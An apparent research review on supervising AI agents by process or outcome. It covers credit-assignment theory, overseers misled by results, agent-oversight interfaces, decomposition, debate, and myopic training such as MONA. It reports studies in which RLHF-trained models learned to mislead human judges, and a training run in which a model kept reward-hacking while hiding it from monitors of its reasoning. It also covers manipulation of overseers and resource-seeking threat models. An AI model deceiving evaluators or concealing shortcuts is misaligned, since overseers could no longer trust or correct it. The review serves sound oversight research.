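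They express this idea as a lower bound on information:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side measures how much the model's written reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$ beyond $R$, what the model had worked out before it began writing. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ just before the writing began, the second is the uncertainty corresponding to a prediction error rate of $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about $D$ that would remain if every step label were known.

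For example, suppose solutions initially seem equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If 10 per cent of the model's predictions are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, where the step labels almost determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, as they might in an agent task, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

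Even 0.53 bits might only amount to knowing that *some* step is wrong. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to locate mistakes, and one model in the experiments, an older Qwen model, didn't. It quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step-checking peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut for spotting bad solutions without working out where they went wrong.

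### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues consider a developer with a fixed collection of past attempts, each $H$ steps long and labelled only with its total reward. They prove that learning from these totals needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Their bound on the amount of data needed grows with the cube of $H$, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the bound by 8 if everything else stays the same.

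The method fits a score to every step so that the scores add up to the recorded totals. In a two-step task, for example, the agent might choose A or B and then C or D. If A and C earned 5, A and D earned 3, and B and C earned 4, then replacing C with D lowers the total by 2 and replacing A with B lowers it by 1. B and D should therefore earn 2, even though no attempt combined them. The totals don't determine how the 5 divides between A and C, but the division doesn't affect which plan is best.

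The theorem has a coverage condition, which is that the past attempts must include, often enough, whatever the new policy would do. For every situation and action, the developer compares how often the new policy would reach it with how often it appears in the data. An action that the new policy takes in 10 per cent of attempts and that appears in 1 per cent of the data has a ratio of 10. If $C$ is the largest such ratio, the error in estimating the new policy's total reward is at most about

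$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of past attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The data don't have to include the new policy's complete sequences of actions. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, earlier choices don't change the situation at later steps, and the choices in past attempts were random. Any particular sequence of 20 choices appears about once in a million attempts, but each single choice appears in half of them, so $C$ is only 2.

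This advantage can disappear for language models. If each situation includes all the text written so far, the last one contains the whole sequence, and $C$ in the example rises to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering complete sequences. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is much weaker unless the developer can treat differently worded texts as the same situation.

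In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect their own data as they learn. They find that outcome feedback is enough under a similar coverage condition, but they also construct tasks with only two steps where it does far worse than step feedback. In these tasks, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with $d^2$ under step feedback and exponentially with $d$ under outcome feedback, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward.

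Polynomial factors can also matter in practice. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, finds that for a task with $H$ steps, labels on intermediate steps can reduce the number of labelled examples needed by a factor of order $H/\ln H$. Ignoring constants, that is about 7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100. The reduction would matter to a developer who waits a year for each result, though perhaps not to one who can check answers by computer.

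### Why reward progress?

A developer with Monte Carlo estimates could reward each step by the value of the position it reaches, or by its advantage, which is the change in value. Jia and colleagues prove that when steps are rewarded by the advantage function of any policy, the policy with the highest total reward is also the best policy for the original task. Rewarding steps by value instead can lead to a worse policy.

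Suppose a solver chooses between an unusual approach and a routine one, then chooses how to finish. A completer that picks each approach half the time succeeds 20 per cent of the time after the unusual first step and 60 per cent after the routine one, or 40 per cent overall. However, the best way of finishing the unusual approach always works, while the best way of finishing the routine one works 70 per cent of the time.

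| | Unusual approach | Routine approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of success with the best finish** | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Total if each step earns its value** | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| **Total if each step earns its advantage** | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

Rewarding value favours the routine approach because it looks promising halfway through. Rewarding advantage favours the unusual one, because the changes add up to the final chance of success minus the starting 0.4, and the halfway estimate cancels out. For the same reason, reward shaping based on changes in a fixed score doesn't alter which behaviour is best.

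*Rewarding Progress* (2024) had already recommended advantages computed with a completer different from the model in training. The theorem allows any completer, but some help more than others. If the completer always fails, or always recovers from mistakes, its success rate doesn't change until the model itself takes the last step. All the reward then arrives at the end, as with ordinary outcome feedback.

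### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion to Jia and colleagues. In a long process, later steps may repair an early mistake or spoil good early work. The results that follow a good early step and a bad one therefore become harder to tell apart as the process gets longer. Emadi calculates how far back from the result a developer can still judge a step:

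$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

- $n$ is the number of completed attempts with known outcomes.
- $\Delta^2$ measures how much the situation just after a good step differs from the situation just after a bad one, with 0 meaning no difference.
- $\eta$ is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step, from 0 to 1.
- $H_{\text{crit}}$, the *critical horizon*, is the greatest number of steps before the outcome at which $n$ outcomes could reveal whether a step was good.

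After $k$ more steps, at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$ of the difference is left, and detecting it takes roughly $1/(\eta^k\Delta^2)$ outcomes. Setting that number equal to $n$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula.

With 10,000 samples and $\Delta^2=0.2$, the numerator is ln(2,000), or about 7.6. The critical horizon is then about 47 steps if $\eta$ is 0.85 and 72 if it is 0.90. In Emadi's example of a factory with 50 production stages, a final test is enough if $\eta$ is 0.90, but at least one earlier inspection is needed if it is 0.85.

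Small changes in the process can produce that difference in $\eta$. If work is always either good or bad, and each later step switches it with probability $p$, then $\eta=(1-2p)^2$. An $\eta$ of 0.90 corresponds to a switch about 2.6 per cent of the time, and 0.85 to about 3.9 per cent. Collecting more data has less effect, since doubling the number of samples extends the horizon by only about 7 steps when $\eta$ is 0.90 and 4 when it is 0.85.

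Running many continuations from the same starting point also has limits. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between the results of a language model's repeated attempts at grade-school problems. With that correlation, any number of continuations from one starting point gives no more information about a type of step across many problems than about two independent ones would. But eight separately sampled continuations still count as eight for estimating a completer's success rate from one particular step.

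### Why the two results are compatible

Emadi's explanation is that the coverage condition fails in long processes where any step can go wrong. Suppose past attempts got each of 100 steps right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruined the result. Only about one attempt in 38,000 would succeed, so a set of 10,000 would probably contain no successes. A policy that never made a mistake would succeed every time, so the ratio $C$ would be about 38,000, and Jia and colleagues' own bound would require a huge amount of data.

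The two theories also differ in their goals. Jia and colleagues want a policy whose total reward is close to the best possible, so they can tolerate errors about steps that barely affect the total. Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good, however little it affected the result. At the critical horizon, with 10,000 samples and about half of attempts succeeding, taking a good step instead of a bad one raises the chance of success by at most about half a percentage point.

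Failing to detect a step's small effect on the outcome does little harm if the effect is small because later steps usually repair early mistakes. But the effect may also be small because the agent will probably make a fatal mistake later anyway, in which case the same step could matter a great deal to a better agent. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its own work, and this ability to repair mistakes may partly explain why feedback on final answers alone was enough to train it.

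Emadi leaves estimating $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$ from data to future work, so 47 and 72 steps are not measured limits for language models. The simulations that confirmed the predicted decay used artificial processes that met the theory's assumptions.

### Where to check, and how to add up the scores

An overseer can get around the critical horizon without judging every step by adding checks partway through, so that earlier steps can be judged from a nearer result. Emadi proves that if information fades at the same rate throughout, even spacing is best for the hardest step to judge, the one furthest from its next check. A 200-step process with $\eta=0.85$ and the same data as before needs at least four checks, one every 40 steps. Checks should be closer together where information fades faster. At $\eta=0.7$, the same data reach back only 21 steps.

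In a simulated 20-step process with three checks, spacing the checks evenly reduced the worst-case error by 40 to 47 per cent compared with placing them early, late or at random. The overseer must still be able to judge the state of the work at each check, but doesn't need to follow everything in between.

Developers who collect step scores also have to decide how to combine them. If each of 100 steps is 99 per cent reliable and the errors are independent, an average of 99 steps will be correct, but all 100 will be correct only about 37 per cent of the time ($0.99^{100}$). The second figure is the relevant one for a proof that fails if any step is wrong, yet an agent trained on the sum of its step scores would seem nearly perfect. Emadi examined 50 solutions by a language model and found that 16 per cent scored at least 0.8 for the share of correct steps but still reached the wrong answer.

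Multiplying the steps' reliabilities gives the right target but makes early training difficult. In a 100-step task where each step is 95 per cent reliable, a small improvement to one step changes the product only 0.6 per cent as much as it changes the sum. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the agent improves.

### When the labels are wrong

Both theories assume that the labels are correct. Jia and colleagues take each recorded total to be the sum of the real rewards. In Emadi's basic model, the final inspection correctly shows whether the work succeeded. An extension allows for inspection errors, which weaken the signal much as an extra step would. Neither theory helps an overseer who consistently approves the wrong results.

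If an answer key lists 12 when the right answer is 14, continuations that reach 12 count as successes, so the steps that lead to 12 score well. If there is no answer key and the overseer approves whatever looks convincing, a step's score measures how likely it is to lead to work that looks convincing.

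## What happens when work only looks right, and can help with judging fix it?

An agent that learns from approval can get more of it by doing better work or by making its work look better. Training reinforces both whenever the overseer can't tell them apart. Experiments show that this training can make people worse at judging finished results, and showing them the agent's steps doesn't reliably help.

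### Results that fool the judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One of their models read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers could check both models' work because people with no time limit had agreed on the right answers to the passage questions, and each coding problem came with 34 tests on average.

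The models didn't train on those checks. They trained on three cheaper substitutes for human judgement:

- a reward model that had learned from people's ratings of answers and arguments about the passages
- a reward model that had learned from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies
- for programs, a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own

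Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write tests and run the code. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer or program came from a model before or after training.

| What the model trained on | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
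|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers about passages | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| ChatbotArena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| The two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while the models barely improved at the tasks. The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions.

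An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than chance, since a coin toss between two possible answers would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. If half the model's answers were right, $J$, the measure of surviving signal that Gupta and Joshi use, would have fallen from about 0.14 to −0.17. With $J$ below zero, further training on these people's verdicts would push the model towards wrong answers.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The increase in errors was also widespread, with between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators making more mistakes after training, depending on the reward.

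After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their invented evidence was more plausible, and their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the kind of test that people write. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. When the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

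Wen and colleagues tried to catch the problem with a *probe*, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is flawed. Probing did little better than chance on the models in this experiment, although an earlier probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Spot checks can also fail, because the developer who makes them can be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

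People with more time would presumably have caught more of the mistakes, but developers who collect thousands of judgements have to limit the time for each one. The models were also small, and it's less clear how the result carries over to much stronger models, which make fewer mistakes on tasks like these but may also produce more convincing arguments for the mistakes they do make.

### Judges who see only part of the work

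Even an unbiased overseer with enough time can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) works out what training does in that case.

Suppose a robot cleans a bedroom whose owner can't see under the bed. A thorough clean is worth 10, but the owner rates it 8 because they are unsure about the hidden floor. If the robot sweeps the dirt under the bed and uses the time saved to polish the visible floor, the result is worth only 5, but the owner rates it 9. The owner's overestimate has grown from 0 to 4, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. The robot could instead clean everything and photograph each corner. The photographs take time, so the result is worth 9, and the owner rates it 9. The robot has given up 1 point of value to correct the owner's underestimate, which is called *overjustification*. Both behaviours earn a higher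 rating than the thorough clean.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that training on such ratings leads to at least one of these problems whenever the best-rated policy isn't truly the best and the truly best policy isn't the best-rated. The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Write $J$ for the average true value of a policy (not the measure of signal above), $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the average value that the overseer believes it has, and $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$ for the overseer's average overestimate and underestimate. Then

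$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\overline{E}^+-\overline{E}^-.$$

The best-rated policy has a higher rating ($J_{\text{obs}}$) but a lower true value ($J$) than the truly best policy. Raters' overestimates of its value must therefore be larger, or their underestimates smaller. Larger overestimates together with a higher rating are called deceptive inflation, and smaller underestimates together with a lower true value are called overjustification.

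If the overseer is mistaken only about what happened, a developer who knew the mistake could correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball in the video. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the person believed they saw. The developer would then count it as evidence that grasping is good, but not as evidence in favour of hovering.

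In their model, a person values a set of features, and the score for an observation $o$ is

$$G_O(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega),$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much they like it. Suppose a rater cares about whether the hand holds the ball and whether it has knocked anything over. She gives 5 to a video in which she believes the hand is holding the ball and has knocked nothing over, and 2 to one in which she believes it is holding the ball but has knocked over a cup. Holding the ball must then be worth 5 to her and knocking something over −3. If the hand in the first video was really just in front of the ball, the developer can change its score from 5 to 0.

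The calculation fails if her beliefs don't vary enough. If she thought that the hand both held the ball and knocked something over in every video, her scores would reveal only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs cover, in a precise mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

The developer also has to know what the rater believed and what the agent really did, in terms of features the rater cares about. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of those features. They suggest using large AI models to help build an approximate one, but haven't tested this. The approach seems more promising for mistakes about physical facts, such as where a hand was, than for mistakes about whether an argument works. A developer who could measure whether a proof is correct, for example, wouldn't need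 to ask the rater.

### Steps that fool the judge

Another response to hidden work is to show the overseer every step. Developers already do this with *computer-use agents*, AI systems that operate a web browser and other software for someone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find mistakes this way. They used an agent called Magentic-UI, which shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with such agents.

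In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. None of those three reached the correct answer.

The second study asked people to judge results that the agent had already produced. The researchers compared three ways of summarising the work:

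- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written justification with links to the evidence
- a checklist of requirements the result had to meet, plus the assumptions the agent had made

People correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the written justification and 65 per cent with the checklist. With all three, they did much better on results that were right. The flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process, was therefore the worst for finding mistakes. However, each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

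When they wrongly accepted a result, six of the twelve participants explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The process may well have been reasonable. Visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and adding them up is a sensible plan, but the agent can follow it and still use the wrong price. These participants had checked whether the approach was valid, but not in enough detail to see the mistake.

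Hiding the process didn't solve the problem either. Some people found mistakes because they noticed that a step was missing, and many felt lost when they couldn't see how the agent had reached its result. People using the checklist went back to the agent's full record more often than those using the other two displays. They also took the longest, about nine minutes for each wrong result.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking on a requirement showed the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some results with this interface and some with the original one. They found mistakes faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent with the old one. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each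 interface, but their average confidence in those mistaken judgments was higher with the new one, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. With only 12 participants, the study is too small to settle whether the interface helps a little or not at all, but it does show that a more convenient account of the agent's steps can make people more confident without improving their judgment.

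### Penalising what an agent writes

The people in those studies weren't training the agent. If developers train an agent on judgements of its written steps, it can learn to write steps that get better judgements, whether or not its actions change.

Google saw this happen by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

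If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. An overseer who looked for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working very well.

In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the silence. It was a single small run and not part of any released Google model, but Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

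This is a serious problem for feedback on reasoning steps, but training on written steps is safer when the steps are part of the product than when they only describe how the model produced it. The proofs that DeepSeek's verifier graded are an example of the safer case. A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it, but if it leaves a dubious step out of a proof, the proof has a gap.

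### Breaking the work into parts

Ought proposes dividing a long task into short subtasks that people can understand and judge separately, instead of asking them to follow an account of the whole. In this approach, called *factored cognition*, people demonstrate or rate each subtask, and developers train the system on these demonstrations and ratings. Deciding how to divide a task is also a subtask, so the system can learn to do that too.

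For example, a system that answers questions from the web could use one model to turn the question into search queries, another to pick out relevant extracts, and a third to condense them into an answer. Each model would be trained on people's feedback on its own step. An outcome-based approach would instead train the whole system together on whether people liked the final answer.

Ought argues that this would change which tasks AI becomes good at. Outcome feedback will first improve AI systems at tasks with quick and plentiful results, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. Policy and long-term planning will fall behind unless developers can break them into pieces that people can judge now. The other argument, about safety, is that training doesn't push the whole system towards corrupting a final measurement if each part learns only to do its own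 job well and people understand why that job is there.

The argument for safety depends on training each part of a system for its own role and keeping it in that role. Separate parts alone aren't enough. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at an expert level, contains a network that seems to model the game, but its developers trained all its networks together to choose winning moves, so that network doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognise.

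It could be difficult to keep a system built from understandable parts that way. Ought accepts that a developer can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on the final result, and that systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. It hopes that a system built from understandable parts could preserve its structure by rejecting any change that improved the results but made a part's role less clear. A commenter on Ought's essay asked why the people running the system would keep such a rule under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter thought cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to win, since one vision network can serve many different robots.

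Expert time is also scarce, and it might do more good if experts spent it specifying the outcome. In an hour, an expert can judge only a few steps, although a reward model may generalise from them, whereas a test written in that hour can be applied to every attempt the agent makes. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this argument. Rewarding the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests taught it to mislead people, while rewarding it for correct programs, meaning those that passed all the tests, made it better at programming. But correctness could be rewarded only because people had already written dozens of tests for each problem. Experts cannot write a comparable test for a forecast about 2050, however much time they have, and Ought's case is strongest for work of that kind.

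The harder problem for decomposition is that sound parts can make an unsound whole. Two drugs can each be safe for a patient and dangerous together, so two reviewers who each check one prescription will approve a harmful treatment. Nor does the fault have to involve anything so visible as a clash. Suppose an AI system looks for benefits of iron supplements in 20 independent ways, each with a proper statistical test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. If the supplements do nothing, the chance that at least one test finds a benefit is

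$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

If someone runs 20 tests and reports only the one that succeeded, a reviewer will find nothing wrong with that test. The mistake is in selecting it, and the reviewer can't see the other 19. This differs from small errors accumulating over a long chain, because here every part can be free of error.

A designer can add a subtask to check how many tests the system ran or whether the patient's drugs interact, but only if they have thought of the problem. Someone who doesn't know that drugs can interact won't add that check. Decomposition therefore reduces the knowledge needed to judge each part, but someone still has to know how the parts affect each other.

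The checklist for computer-use agents is a small test of decomposition, applied to judging the work instead of doing it. It replaced the question of whether the result was correct with several narrower questions, each with its own evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often checked the parts where correctness was clear, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant reported being able to check individual facts but having to trust that the agent's search was complete. No single item of evidence can establish completeness, because it depends on the whole search.

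### Critics and debaters

An overseer who doesn't know which parts to check can ask another AI system for help. In *critique*, a model lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides whether they are real. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. Both are meant to reduce a large judgement to a small one. A person who would never read the whole record of the aquarium task could still check a critic's claim that the agent made up the youth price.

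How much this helps depends on whether the overseer can tell real faults from invented ones. Suppose a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. An overseer who believes every objection adds nothing to the critic's judgment, accepting 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejecting 20 per cent of right ones, so the surviving signal is $1-0.2-0.2=0.6$. If the overseer instead upholds every genuine objection and dismisses three-quarters of the false ones, only 5 per cent of right answers are rejected and the signal rises to $1-0.2-0.05=0.75$. In both cases, the overseer still accepts the 20 per cent of wrong answers that the critic misses.

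Critics can invent faults, as DeepSeek found with its proof verifier. DeepSeek trained a second model to check the verifier's objections, and this worked for proofs partly because mathematicians could supply reliable initial grades.

The case for debate depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. Wen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Training made their model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and replaced obvious fallacies with subtle ones, which would leave an opponent with fewer clear flaws to point out. But their evaluators heard only one side. An opponent could have told them which piece of evidence was invented, and they could have checked that against the passage they were given.

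Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tried to help human judges with decomposition, automatically written tests, critique and debate, but that most of this work hadn't tested the aids on subtle, misleading errors. They mentioned one exception, a 2022 study of critiques. An aid that catches ordinary mistakes may help much less with the mistakes that remain after an agent is trained on people's approval.

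### Can AI models judge research?

An AI critic is most useful where people most need help, which includes work that no test can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge AI safety research proposals. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals on which the researchers had expressed strong confidence. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the resulting preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

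A judge this weak adds little as a second opinion. Suppose a researcher is right 77 per cent of the time, a model is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the researcher is right with probability

$$\frac{0.77\times0.4}{0.77\times0.4+0.23\times0.6}\approx 0.69,$$

so the best policy is always to follow the researcher and ignore the model. Even if three independent models all disagreed with the researcher, it would be about an even bet who was right. Three independent models may also be hard to find, since AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. A model could still help by pointing out a flaw that the researcher can confirm, which TASTE doesn't measure.

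The calculation also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, though nobody knows whether they are. The selection of pairs favours cases where experts agree, but experts can agree on a mistake. A model that correctly preferred an unfashionable proposal would lose points, just as AlphaGo's surprising move would have scored badly if experts had judged it before the game ended. Baig and colleagues use human judgement as the standard because they have no better one for this kind of work.

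Models do much better at research when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems of the kind AI developers work on. Each model designed experiments, received the results from a separate coding agent, and decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute for its experiments (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* used different tasks and models, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of how much seeing results helps. But models in *TasteVal* could see when they had chosen a bad experiment and choose a better one, while models in *TASTE* had to judge proposals that nobody had carried out.

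## Should the overseer judge a plan in advance or wait to see what follows?

An overseer who judges a plan in advance has to predict its results. Waiting lets the overseer look at them, but by then the agent may have changed how they look. Two training methods from 2025, MONA and RLHS, are based on opposite answers to this question, partly because they address different failures. Much of the debate over these approaches predates both methods.

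### Agents that seek approval

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as similar in aim to MONA. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. TAMER agents choose actions in much the same way. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it expects to bring about some result.

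In chess, for example, a goal-directed agent plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed agent plays the moves that its overseer thinks are good and never plays a winning move that the overseer would reject. Because the approval-directed agent acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the overseer, it can play no better than the weaker of the two.

Christiano accepted that limit because he expected approval-directed agents to fail gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from the people who could correct it. An approval-directed agent whose overseer rates actions carelessly will do careless work, and somebody will probably notice. Christiano hoped to raise the limit over time by strengthening the overseer and the agent together.

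The overseer still has to know how much worse one action is than another, as well as which is best. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a fatal crossing 0, and the detour 0.995 because it is only a little slower, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99, so the agent takes it.

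### Ngo and Shah on short-sighted training

In 2020, AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued online about whether myopic training makes agents safer. Shah later became the senior author of the MONA paper.

Ngo's first objection was that rating actions in advance only moves the burden of prediction from the agent to the overseer. AlphaGo's developers needed a program that could determine who had won. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move instead. The same problem arises when an agent sends an email and the overseer can't tell whether it was a good one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to rate the email before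 seeing the reply.

His second objection was that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. Any set of approval ratings $M(s,a)$ can be turned into rewards that lead an ordinary, far-sighted learner to the same choices:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Suppose a doctor rates ordering a scan at 0.6, and the best recommendation after the scan at 0.5. Without discounting, the formula gives the scan a reward of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The best recommendation then earns its full 0.5 because nothing follows it. The total is 0.6, which equals the doctor's rating of the scan. A recommendation rated at 0.3 would make the total 0.4. An agent that maximises the total makes the same choices as one that maximises each rating, and either agent might need to plan far ahead to predict what the doctor will approve of.

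Shah agreed that rating actions is a serious handicap if people can specify the reward correctly, that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward (at least when there are few possible actions), and that myopic training doesn't reliably produce myopic thinking. But he saw little point in converting approval into reward, because the agent would then have to repeat the credit assignment the overseer had already done.

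Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available, whereas a small error in approval probably won't, because somebody would have to approve of the disastrous steps. He gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles to collect points, which no person watching would have approved of. He conceded that a person handing out rewards might have stopped the circling too, but he thought people were better at approving actions than at setting rewards.

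Ngo replied that overseers must consider a plan's predicted consequences for their approval ratings to train a useful agent, and that this brings back the danger. If an overseer approves of whatever will lead to more berries, the agent learns to gain resources and influence, because those lead to more berries. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove when they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice this could just as well penalise it through the reward.

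They also disagreed about whether the overseer could look at the consequences before judging. Shah had suggested letting the agent finish and then rating each action separately. Ngo called this *semi-myopia* and pointed out that it restores the incentive to manipulate. If the agent's first ten actions trick the overseer into liking the eleventh state, the overseer will go back and approve of all ten. Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't wait that many actions before judging. Ngo accepted that waiting would remove some of the handicap he had complained about. He also corrected his original article, which had confused two ways of using later results.

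Ngo thought that an agent could manipulate an overseer through the overseer's own predictions. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda for AI. If the overseer judged the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book, the predicted propaganda could persuade them. An overseer who couldn't predict the text in that much detail would be safe, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could supervise complex work, such as choosing the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it. That doubt seems too general, since an engineer can approve a bolt because it meets a specification, without predicting the launch. It is more convincing for work whose parts nobody has specified in advance.

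By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed on where they differed. Shah believed that people can rate an action without estimating its consequences, partly because they mostly act on learned habits and rules of thumb. Ngo doubted that such ratings would be enough to train a capable agent. But Shah was assuming an overseer more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He conceded that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to evaluate the consequences. Ngo conceded that plans lasting years or decades require predictions anyway, because developers can't wait for the results.

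### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. MONA puts the overseer's forecast in place of the later rewards, so its agent maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to work out what each agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if its action can change that thing and thereby affect its score. They prove that an ordinary agent has this incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has it only over the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer rating its current action, but training gives it no reason to prepare a deception that would benefit it later.

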